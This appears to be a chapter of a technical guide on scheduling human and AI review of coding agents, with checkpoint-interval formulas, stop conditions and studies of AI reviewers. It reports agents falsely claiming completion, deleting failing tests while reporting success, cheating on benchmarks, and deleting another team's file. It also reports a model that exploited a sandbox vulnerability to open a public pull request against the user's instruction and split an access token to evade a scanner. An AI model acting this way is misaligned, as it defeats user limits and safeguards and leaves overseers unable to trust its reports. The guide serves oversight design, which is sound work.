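| Number of reviews | Lines in each | Fixed time | Reading time | Total |
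| --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 1 | 400 | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| 8 | 50 | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 16 | 25 | 240 | 80 | 320 |

Going from one review to four adds 45 minutes and splits the 80 minutes of reading into four 20-minute sessions. Given the evidence on large changes, the reviewer will probably find more problems this way. With 16 reviews, interruptions take up three-quarters of the total time. In practice, reading time also rises a little with more reviews, because agents often rewrite code that someone has already read.

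The fixed part is small for a developer who is already following the run and much larger for one who returns to it the next morning. The agent can reduce it with a short report of what it changed, what it assumed and which tests it ran. Some reviews have hardly any proportional part. For example, somebody from finance needs about five minutes to check a sample file, whether the export behind it has 50 lines or 500.

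Many organisations have kept runs very short despite the fixed cost. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed agent builders between July and October 2025. Of 60 agents in production or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The teams they interviewed said they limited steps because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and responses had to be quick.

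The figure is a poor guide to coding agents in late 2026. The surveyed agents worked in 26 fields, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services, and most of the systems in the accompanying interviews followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Pan and colleagues note that coding agents are unusual because compilers and tests can check their work quickly, whereas an agent working in insurance may get no feedback until a claim fails. The models were also much weaker, and the best time horizon was less than a tenth of today's. The survey recorded what teams chose to do but didn't test whether a longer limit would have worked as well.

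### Several agents and one reviewer

One person can start several agents at once, but the agents then compete for that person's attention. Suppose each agent works for two hours on average, stops at a checkpoint and waits until somebody has reviewed its work. A review takes 20 minutes on average, and one person does all of them in order of arrival. If run times and review times vary randomly (exponentially, in the usual model), queueing theory gives these averages:

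| Agents | Reviewer busy | Wait before a review starts | Share of time each agent works |
| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 1 | 14% | 0 minutes | 86% |
| 3 | 41% | 6 minutes | 82% |
| 6 | 74% | 23 minutes | 74% |
| 9 | 92% | 55 minutes | 62% |
| 12 | 99% | 103 minutes | 49% |

The wait for review grows slowly at first and then steeply as the number of agents rises, because a busy reviewer has no spare time to catch up when two agents finish at once. Going from six agents to twelve raises the amount of reviewed work by only about a third. The reviewer's time also limits the gain from faster agents. If the six agents each finished in one hour instead of two, their combined output would rise by 29%.

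The figures in the table are for a full-time reviewer. A developer who can spare two hours of an eight-hour day has a quarter of that capacity, so even three agents would take up all of their review time.

Agents that start a new task instead of waiting are never idle, but their unreviewed work piles up. With five such agents, the average wait is 100 minutes, and with six or more the backlog grows without limit. Requirements can change while the work waits, and later tasks may build on changes that nobody has checked. The company that He and colleagues studied shortened its review queue by letting many changes bypass detailed human review. A team can also give the reviewer less to read by limiting the number of agents or automating part of the checking.

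### What tests and AI reviewers can take over

Automated tests take almost none of a person's time once they exist, but they catch only errors that somebody has stated as a rule. An AI reviewer can also catch errors that no rule covers, because it reads the change and the surrounding code.

Yang and colleagues measured how many bugs AI agents catch when they review code. They gave the agents 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and checked whether the agent identified the bug in its first five comments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average of about $3 and ten minutes per review. The best result five months earlier was 47.7%, and newer models have come out since.

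The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each group made up half the sample, so a team using both kinds of reviewer would have caught all of the first half and 64.2% of the second, or 82.1% overall. This is a good argument for adding an AI reviewer, but 82.1% overestimates what the pair would catch in practice, because the sample can't include bugs that nobody has discovered. People did better than the AI reviewers on code that would be hard to maintain, and worse on severe bugs and reliability problems.

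AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 pull requests from two private codebases at a large company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. Some reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions of the change. If the billing agent describes its work as "exports one row per invoice", an AI reviewer will probably confirm that the code does so. It is more likely to object if the team also gives it finance's account of what the file is for.

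An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save people time. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the benchmark measured only whether one of them matched the known bug. Somebody has to decide which of the others matter. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close.

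An AI reviewer may be more useful during the run, before a person looks at the work. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent model reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have detected most of the failures they traced, but they didn't test this. Still, having a model compare the work with the request every half hour costs a few dollars and interrupts nobody, so a team can use it far more often than a human checkpoint.

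## Calculating the interval between reviews

Reviewing an agent more often increases the time lost to interruptions but reduces the time spent redoing work. Computer operators faced the same trade-off with crashes in the 1970s, and their formula for balancing the two needs only small changes to fit a coding agent.

### How often to save a program that may crash

A long program could lose hours of work when the machine failed, so operators had it save its state from time to time. Saving too often wasted machine time, and saving too rarely meant long reruns. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the best compromise:

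interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

Suppose a save takes s minutes, the machine fails every M minutes on average, and the program saves every t minutes. Saving takes up a share s/t of the running time. On average, a crash comes halfway between two saves and destroys t/2 minutes of work, so crashes waste a share t/(2M). As t grows, the first share shrinks and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives Young's formula.

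His example was an IBM 360/50 computer on which programs ran for an average of 14.7 hours between failures. Each save took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes.

Young assumed that failures occur at random and that the operator notices each one immediately. The second assumption doesn't hold for agents, because a wrong guess, such as that each invoice has only one row, doesn't stop the run.

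### The version for agents

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted the formula to errors that stay hidden until somebody checks. In its model, an agent has n units of work to do, and a reviewer checks the work after every k units. If the reviewer finds an error, the agent returns to the last approved state and redoes everything since. The chance of a fatal error in each unit is e, provided none has occurred before. Each review uses the equivalent of c units of agent work.

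An attempt at a segment costs k + c. It succeeds only if all k units are right, which has a probability of (1 − e)^k, so a segment takes (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. With n/k segments, the expected total cost is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k)

To find the cheapest k, write b for −ln(1 − e), which is almost the same as e when errors are rare. The logarithm of T(k)/n is ln(1 + c/k) + bk. Its slope is zero when k² + ck = c/b, and solving that equation gives the best interval:

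k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/b) − c)

When errors are rare and reviews are quick, this is roughly √(c/e). It lacks the factor of 2 in Young's formula because a hidden error wastes a whole segment of work, whereas a crash wastes half a segment on average.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with an artificial arithmetic task. In each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. Each chain had 16 steps, and an error in one step made every later number wrong. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked each segment without error, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls.

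For these three values, the formula gives best intervals of 4.0, 7.1 and 11.6 steps. Among the intervals tested, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively used the fewest calls, as the researchers had forecast from separate data. For a check every four steps, with each check counted as one call, they had forecast 24.4 calls per chain and measured 24.2. They also fixed a rule in advance for choosing between several policies, including repeated sampling with a vote, checks on single steps, and going back after a failed check. Using this rule, they chose a check every four steps. In a test on 100 new chains per policy, it used the fewest calls of the policies that kept failures below 10%, and one chain failed. In another set of 100 chains without checks, 49 failed.

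This is good evidence that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but the researchers designed the task to meet most of them. The checker was perfect, checking a long segment took no more work than checking a short one, and nobody could misunderstand the request. The formula also assumes the same error rate at every step, but the rate varied sharply from one number to another. The forecasts were still accurate, which is mildly encouraging for tasks that fit the assumptions less well.

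### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own figures. Work is measured in human-hours. A review takes 20 minutes regardless of the amount of work, the agent does a human-hour of work in 6 minutes, and a minute of the agent's time is worth as much as a minute of the reviewer's. A review is therefore equivalent to c = 20/6 = 3.33 human-hours of agent work. Assuming a constant hazard, METR's time horizon of 27 human-hours gives a hazard of b = ln 2/27 = 0.0257.

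The formula gives k* = 9.8 human-hours, or 59 minutes of running time. The table shows the cost of other intervals.

| Human-hours between reviews | Running time | Chance that a segment is right | Minutes per finished human-hour |
| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 1 | 6 min | 97% | 26.7 |
| 4 | 24 min | 90% | 12.2 |
| 6 | 36 min | 86% | 10.9 |
| 10 | 60 min | 77% | 10.3 |
| 16 | 96 min | 66% | 10.9 |
| 27 | 162 min | 50% | 13.5 |
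| 40 | 240 min | 36% | 18.2 |

The last column adds up running, reviewing and redoing. This total stays within about 6% of its minimum for any interval between 6 and 16 human-hours. It is high only for very short and very long intervals, so a team needs little more than the right order of magnitude.

The inputs to this calculation are poor, but an approximate interval is good enough. METR (2026) notes that its choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. If the true horizon is 13.5 human-hours, the best interval is 6.6 human-hours, and if it is 54, the best interval is 14.5. A team that reviewed every 9.8 human-hours would spend at most about 5% more than necessary in either case.

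A 5-hour horizon is a more cautious assumption for everyday requests, which omit details that METR's instructions spell out. It gives b = 0.139 and an interval of 3.5 human-hours, or 21 minutes of running time. The shortcut √(c/e) would give 5.1 human-hours, almost 50% too long, so the full formula is safer unless errors are rare.

A horizon measures human labour, not running time, as METR (2026) stresses, so the interval in minutes also depends on the agent's speed. If the agent in the example became twice as fast at the same reliability, it could do 6.67 human-hours of work in the time a review takes. The best interval would lengthen to 13.1 human-hours of work but shorten to 39 minutes of running time.

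The export, email and import from the billing project add up to about ten human-hours, so with the longer horizon the formula gives a single review at the end. An early check of a sample file is still reasonable because it takes a bookkeeper only about five minutes. With c = 5/6, the best interval falls to 5.3 human-hours, which is soon after the four-hour export. Shorter reviews can therefore be more frequent, provided they still catch the errors that matter.

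### Why reading time does not justify waiting

The example assumed that a review takes 20 minutes however much there is to read. In practice, part of the cost is fixed and part grows with the work, so a better description is c0 + c1·k. Putting this into the cost formula and taking out a common factor gives

T(k) = n(1 + c1)(1 + c′/k)(1 − e)^(−k), where c′ = c0/(1 + c1)

This has the same form as before, with c′ in place of c. Postponing a review spreads the fixed part over more work, but it doesn't reduce the amount to read. It slightly increases the reading, because a reviewer who rejects a segment must also read the new version. If review had no fixed part, c′ would be zero and the best interval would be as short as possible.

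Suppose the fixed part of a review takes 15 minutes, the agent changes 30 lines per human-hour of work, and reading a line takes 0.2 minutes, the speed assumed earlier for careful reading. Reading then takes 6 minutes per human-hour of work, the same time the agent took to do the work. So c0 = 2.5, c1 = 1 and c′ = 1.25. The best interval is 6.4 human-hours, compared with 8.7 if reading time is ignored. Reviewers also find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, which is a reason to make the interval somewhat shorter.

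### Errors that the reviewer misses

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every fatal error, but in a typical study, peer reviews catch around 60% of defects. How missed errors affect the interval depends on why the reviewer misses them.

A reviewer may miss an error in one review and find it in a later one. After each miss, the agent builds another segment on the error, and all of those segments must be discarded when the error is found. If each review has a 60% chance of finding an existing error, the best interval in the main example falls from 9.8 human-hours to just under 8.

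A reviewer who doesn't know what finance needs will miss the rows every time. If 40% of fatal errors are ones the reviewer can't recognize, reviews can catch only the other 60%, so each review accomplishes less and the best interval rises to about 13 human-hours. The errors the reviewer can't recognize get through at any interval. Over 40 human-hours of work, the chance of at least one such error is about 34%, and only a different reviewer or a different test can lower it.

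AI reviewers could in principle check the work between human reviews at low cost. Zhao and colleagues calculate how often an expensive, perfect check should run when a cheap, imperfect one follows every step. In their example, 5% of steps are wrong, and the imperfect check accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. Adding the imperfect check lengthens the best interval between perfect checks from about 5 steps to 51 and lowers the total cost per step from 1.81 to 1.41.

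Current AI reviewers may be far from that accuracy. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each judged 2,180 code changes, half of them wrong. The lenient models, including four versions of Claude, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The strict models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct changes. A reviewer that rejected half of all correct work would make the agent do everything about twice. In the worked example, that would take 12 minutes per finished human-hour, already more than the 10.3 minutes for running, human review and rework combined. The best of the lenient reviewers would catch 23% of errors and lengthen the interval from 9.8 human-hours to at most 11.4.

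These results look much worse than those in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where the best AI reviewer found 72% of bugs. This is partly because that benchmark scored the reviewers' comments, while the models in *BOBA* had to accept or reject each change. A schedule that relies on an AI reviewer's verdict needs the reviewer to accept and reject changes accurately. An AI reviewer's comments can still help a person who is reviewing anyway.

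### A falling hazard and changing requirements

The analysis of METR's data that changed Ord's mind suggests that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. For a job of 40 human-hours and an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the optimal schedule under a constant hazard has reviews after 10, 20, 30 and 40 human-hours. If the hazard instead follows a declining Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, the optimal reviews come after about 6, 16, 27 and 40 human-hours.

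If the hazard does decline, the even schedule has only about 1% more overhead than the uneven one. This agrees with research on crashes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that Young's formula is a reasonable first approximation even when failures don't occur at the constant rate he assumed. The main reason for an early review is therefore the chance of revealing a misunderstood request, rather than the shape of the hazard curve.

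Changes in requirements can enter the formula as an extra hazard, because they also make finished work wrong. The formula should include only changes that people discover by looking at the work. The earlier project has 100 requirements and two changes a month, one of which comes from seeing the work. If one developer's month is 168 human-hours, that one change adds 1/168, or 0.006, to b, and the best interval falls from 9.8 human-hours to 8.7. At the Global Development Systems release's peak rate of 16.85% a month, the best interval falls to 5.2 human-hours.

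Both figures are probably too low, because a changed requirement rarely makes a whole segment worthless. Ordinary changes in requirements therefore affect the interval less than the agent's own errors do, but a project whose requirements are still changing rapidly may need reviews about twice as often.

### Cheap agent time and permanent harm

Valuing the agent's minutes as highly as the reviewer's makes sense if a developer is waiting for the result. Overnight, nobody is waiting, and a rejected segment wastes little besides computing. If an agent's minute is worth a tenth of a reviewer's, c rises to 33.3 and the best interval rises to 23 human-hours, or 2.3 hours of running time. The reviewer would then reject 45% of segments.

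The interval has an upper limit even if the agent's time is free. As c grows, k* approaches 1/b, the average amount of work between fatal errors, which is 39 human-hours here. Beyond that point, each review covers more work, but so many segments fail that the reviewer spends more time per finished human-hour. At the limit, 63% of reviews end in rejection, which few people would tolerate. The calculation also overstates the benefit of long runs, because it assumes that a rejection takes no human time beyond the review.

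It also assumes that going back to an approved state repairs everything, which is no longer true once the agent has written to the company's accounts or emailed customers. A regular interval is the wrong tool for this problem, since the harm happens at a particular step. A review just before that step is worthwhile if

chance that the work is wrong × share of errors the reviewer catches × harm > cost of the review

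In the earlier breakdown of a late fix, correcting the accounts took 240 minutes of people's time. A 20-minute review that catches 60% of errors therefore saves time on average if the work has more than a 14% chance of being wrong. The work leading up to the accounting import would take a person ten hours, and by then the chance of an error is about 23%, so the review is worthwhile. If the harm would take 100 hours to put right, review is worthwhile once the chance of an error reaches 0.6%, which happens after the agent has done about 13 minutes' worth of human work.

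### Counting the time it takes to find the mistake

In the checkpoint formula, a rejected segment simply starts again. But a person who finds a bad result usually looks for the step that went wrong, which can take longer than the review itself. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled this behaviour in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking hotels, filling shopping carts and editing images. In 33 of the 40 trials, people checked whether the result was right, went through the history from the beginning to find the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while the agent redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end.

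The model gives each step its own chance of success and its own times for confirming, diagnosing and redoing. Suppose the user has approved everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T[i, j] = time to confirm at j
+ P(no error) × V(j)
+ the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

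V(j) is the shortest expected time remaining once everything up to step j is right. The computer calculates it using dynamic programming, starting from the final step, which is always followed by a check, and working backwards to find the best next check from every earlier point. The user can then look up the next check after each approval. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the computer repeats the calculation for the remaining steps.

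The paper illustrates this with five steps whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. In the published schedule, a user who has approved step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. The checks are further apart where the agent is more reliable.

However, the stated costs don't justify the check after step 3. With those costs, the equation gives about 3.7 units for a user who has approved step 2 and checks after steps 3 and 5, compared with 3.2 for one who waits until step 5. The published schedule may be based on other costs. A longer simulation by Zhou and colleagues better supports the general pattern. It placed four steps with a 75% success rate in the middle of 16 otherwise reliable ones, and more of the checks came at those four steps.

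When errors are rare and all steps are alike, the model reduces to roughly

k ≈ √(2C / (b(R + D)))

where C is the time to confirm a result, and R and D are the times to redo and to diagnose one unit of work. Young's factor of 2 is back, because the agent keeps the good steps before the error and loses only about half a segment. Diagnosis pulls the other way. With the 20-minute review and 27-hour horizon from the worked example, 6 minutes to redo a human-hour of work and 4 minutes to diagnose it, the interval is about 12 human-hours. That is close enough to the earlier answers that the flat cost curve makes the difference unimportant.

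### The study with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised an agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with checks at the points the model calculated and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

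The benefit depended almost entirely on when the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This fits the model, since an early error leaves the most work to redo.

The 13.54% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, even on these tasks. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error, but based on the success rates the researchers used in their model, about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks on those runs only take time. The study also compared the model's schedule only with a single final check. In the researchers' simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly better than placing the best number of checks at random, so most of the gain comes from choosing a sensible number of checks.

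The results apply only loosely to coding agents. The agents were simulated, with fixed timings and planted errors, and the tasks took about four minutes, had 8 to 16 steps, and did not involve programming. Participants could see from a screenshot whether a result was right, which a developer reviewing the billing export could not. The assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step are also low for current models on routine steps. When Zhou and colleagues raised the rate to 99% in a simulated 16-step task, the schedule their model produced had a single check at the end.

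### Adjusting the interval as results come in

Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark figures and updating them after each success or failure, so a team doesn't have to rely on somebody else's benchmark for long. The simplest way to do this for a coding agent is to count fatal errors. If reviewers have found three in 60 human-hours of an agent's work, b is about 0.05, and with the 20-minute review the best interval is 6.7 human-hours. With only three errors, the true rate could easily be half or double this estimate, but the estimate is based on the team's own code and way of writing requests.

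The interval can also change within a run. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one AI model monitor another as it worked on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real software projects. They first tried fixed intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 15 steps. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed on its own, it solved 37 with a check every 3 steps and 22 with a check every 15. The interval made little difference on the 145 tasks the agent had solved alone, but it failed up to 17 of them when monitored, because of either chance or bad advice.

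Nobody knows beforehand which group a task belongs to, so *Cadence* adjusts the interval according to what each check finds. The interval grows by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, each time the monitor finds the work broadly on track. When the monitor finds a serious problem, it discards the agent's next step and the interval returns to its starting value. With this rule the agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did without a monitor. Some of that gain may come from the monitor's advice itself, since in the fixed-interval tests the monitor was a stronger model than the agent. *Opera* (2026), another system with an AI reviewer, keeps a regular interval but adds a review whenever a warning sign appears, then starts the interval again.

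Neither system was tested with human reviewers, whose time costs far more than a monitor's tokens, but the rule is simple enough for people to copy. A developer could first review an unfamiliar task after about 3 human-hours of work, lengthen the gap after each clean review up to a limit such as 16, and go back to 3 after finding a serious error. The limit matters because several clean reviews in a row could also mean the reviewer has stopped looking closely.

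## Conditions that should end a run

The worked example called for a review after about an hour of running time, but a program can detect some kinds of trouble within seconds. The agent may also finish after 20 minutes, and waiting out the hour would only delay the review. Good stop conditions end the run early in both cases, so the review interval becomes the maximum time between reviews.

### Passing the acceptance tests

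The most obvious stop condition is that the software passes all its acceptance tests, which check whether it does what the customer asked for. Claude Code and Codex both have a /goal command that makes the agent keep starting new turns until a stated condition holds. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends naming one objective, one stopping condition, the commands that prove progress, and anything the agent must not change.

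Codex stops when it is confident that it has met the condition, so the model that does the work also judges whether the work is finished. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's built-in instructions tell it to check each requirement against files, command output or test results. In Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after every turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the smaller model's reason guides the agent's next turn.

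Anthropic explains that this second model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent has shown in the conversation. If the agent runs half the tests and reports that all of them pass, the model may not notice. A Stop hook is a safer option. This script starts whenever the agent tries to finish, and it can run the tests itself.

The main weakness of this stop condition is false completion, where a run ends because the agent reports the work as finished when it isn't. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of an account by Anthropic, describes agents that joined a half-built project, saw the existing progress, and declared the whole project finished. They also marked features as complete without trying them from start to finish. In March 2026, Anthropic described an agent that had built a program for making simple video games. The screens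 looked right, but the characters didn't respond to input because the code connecting them to the game was broken.

### Budgets for time, tokens and money

A budget measures what a run has used, in minutes, turns, money or tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example for Codex with a limit of 500,000 tokens and a reminder to the agent every 50,000. When the tokens run out, Codex gets one last turn to summarise what it has done and what remains, then saves its state and pauses. The reviewer can read the summary, but the export may still not work.

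A budget doesn't measure the quality of the work, so a run that failed in its first minute can still use its whole budget. A countdown of remaining tokens could also lead some models to wrap up their work too early. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do this when it estimated that it was near the limit of the text it could hold at once.

A limit is firm only if the harness does the counting. In Claude Code, a developer can add "or stop after 20 turns" to a goal, but the evaluator judges from the conversation whether this condition has been met. If the developer closes the session and resumes it later, Claude Code restores the goal but resets the turn count, timer and token count.

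### A limit on the unreviewed change

Because reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, the harness can also count the lines the agent has added or deleted and stop it before there is too much to review. At 30 changed lines per human-hour of work, the agent reaches 200 lines after about 40 minutes. Stopping immediately would leave the code half edited, so it is better to let the agent get the tests passing again before handing over.

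The harness must count changed lines from the last version a person approved. If it counts from the last commit, an agent that commits often will never reach the limit. The limit can also end a run unnecessarily when the changes are mechanical. Renaming a function throughout a project can change 1,000 lines and leave almost nothing to review.

### The same failure again

The payments company Stripe strictly limits how many times its coding agents can retry after a failed test. The agents, called minions, work unattended and produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, all of which people review. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an agent's code first goes through local checks that take less than five seconds, then through continuous integration (CI), which automatically tests each proposed change with a selection from over three million tests. If a test fails and has no automatic fix,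 the agent gets one more try. After the second round of CI, the work goes back to the engineer.

Stripe says that each round uses tokens, computing and time, and that further rounds bring diminishing returns. It gives no figures for how often a third round would have succeeded, so its limit of two is a judgement. Spotify has found that its agents can correct about half of the changes that an automatic reviewer rejects, which supports allowing at least one more try. Zhao and colleagues found that most successful runs had recovered from an error, so ending every run at its first failed test would stop most of the runs that would otherwise succeed.

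The harness can detect a repeated failure by its test name and error message. But an agent that makes a different wrong guess each time will get different messages, so the rule also needs a cap on the total number of rounds.

A refused action should end a run after fewer repeats than a failed test, because repeatedly attempting something the system has refused is more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the user had told it to post its results only to Slack, while the project's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then opened a public pull request. In another case, a scanner blocked the model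 because it recognised an access token, so the model split the token in two to evade the scanner.

### No measurable progress

Claude Code stops pursuing a goal if the agent goes several turns in a row without using a tool. This catches an agent that only writes text, but not one that checks every minute for a reply that will never come.

The number of failing acceptance tests is a better measure of progress. The harness records the lowest number so far and ends the run after several rounds of testing without a new low. This rule would also end some legitimate work. For example, moving a project to a new library can break every test for an hour before they all pass again. For such work, the developer needs to set intermediate goals, such as "the project compiles".

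When this rule ends a run, the latest version may not be the best. In Anthropic's experiments with website design, an agent revised its work 5 to 15 times in response to a second agent's scores. The scores rose and then levelled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle to the last one. The harness should therefore save every version and hand over the one that passed the most tests.

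### Edits outside the task

Before a run, the developer can list the files the agent may change, and the harness can check the agent's edits against that list. The check is exact and takes little compute, but the list may be wrong. For example, the download button for the billing export might need a change to a stylesheet that nobody thought to list. The list also covers only files, so it would not have stopped the pull request that OpenAI's model opened. If the agent edits a file outside the list, the harness can undo the edit or end the run, but a person should decide whether to extend the list.

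Spotify's agents change code in thousands of software components without direct supervision, and the company uses a model to detect when they do work outside the task. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranks three types of failure by harm. If the agent produces no pull request, somebody may have to make the change by hand, which is a minor annoyance. If the pull request fails in CI, an engineer has to decide whether to repair half-broken code. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but does the wrong thing, because such errors are hard to spot among thousands of changes and could break the live product.

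Spotify's verifiers are programs that deal mainly with CI failures. They format, build and test the code, and each one activates automatically for the kind of project it is meant for. The agent can call them at any time, but only through a general "verify" tool that doesn't reveal what the checks are. All relevant verifiers run again before the agent opens a pull request. If one fails, the pull request is not opened and the user gets an error message.

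After the verifiers run, a language model acting as a judge compares the change with the original prompt. Spotify added this check because some agents refactored code or disabled unreliable tests without being asked. Over thousands of sessions, the judge has vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent went beyond its instructions. After a veto, the agent corrects itself about half the time, so roughly one session in eight stays blocked.

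Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so nobody knows how many of the vetoes were justified or how many bad changes got through. The judge also depends on the prompt, so it would not have caught the missing rows in the billing export.

### Weakened or deleted tests

An agent can satisfy "stop when the tests pass" by removing a test that fails. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a real project. The agent had to convert a set of tests, couldn't get one to work, and deleted it. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning but told the user, with a green check mark, that it had converted the tests.

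Zhang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used a language model to search 8,600 real sessions for such behaviour. In a public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of overstated success, and 1.9% a severe case of the agent weakening tests, review or monitoring without permission. In Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%, so the rates vary a great deal with the users, the models and the work. At 1.8%, a developer with ten sessions a week would meet a severe overstatement about every six weeks. Milder ones are much more common. Tang and colleagues collected about 18 complaints of inaccurate reports per 100 sessions.

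To detect tampering, the harness compares the tests with the approved version and ends the run if the agent has changed or deleted one, or if more tests are skipped than before. Some changes are legitimate, such as updating an old test that expects only two buttons after the agent adds a third, and a person can approve those in a minute. A harder problem is that an agent can pass a test improperly without changing it, by writing an export that gives the right answer only for the three invoices in the test.

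### How often agents cheat

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a task's checks but violates its intent. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results and explains that an agent cheated if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that undermined that goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared server deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

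| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| :-- | --: |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences among the models at the top of the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large for that. A team using one of the bottom models can't rely on the agent's own report that it has finished.

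Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute have produced different rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the model that searched the runs for cheating may have missed some.

Cheating makes a passing test much weaker evidence of success on tasks the agent finds hard than on easy ones. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but only 26.1% honestly, so 37% of the passes were false. If they cheated only when they would otherwise have failed, they passed by cheating in about a fifth of those cases. An agent that cheated at the same rate but could honestly complete 90% of its tasks would produce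 about 2 false passes for every 90 real ones, so only about 2% of its passes would be false.

Instructions reduce cheating but don't end it. In the same study, telling the models not to cheat, listing forbidden methods and warning of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. Precise wording seems to help when a rule is ambiguous. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its "ability" at chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it did so in none of five games.

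The wording of a stop condition can encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. The harness should therefore remove any cheat it catches from records that other agents can read.

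### Checks the agent does not control

The most direct protection is a set of tests that the agent can't read or edit. The harness copies the finished code into a clean environment, restores the original tests and adds the hidden ones. Export code written to fit only three known invoices will then fail on a fourth. Spotify's verifiers offer some of this protection because the agent doesn't know what they check. But each error message reveals a little about the hidden tests, so the agent should get only a few attempts.

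Tests can't cover everything a user might try, so Anthropic had a separate agent operate the finished software. For the second version of its game maker, this evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser. Before any code was written, the evaluator and the building agent agreed on the criteria for "done", including 27 for one part of the program. If a part fell below the threshold on any criterion, it failed and went back to the building agent. When the engineer played the game in this version, the characters moved, which they had not done in the first.

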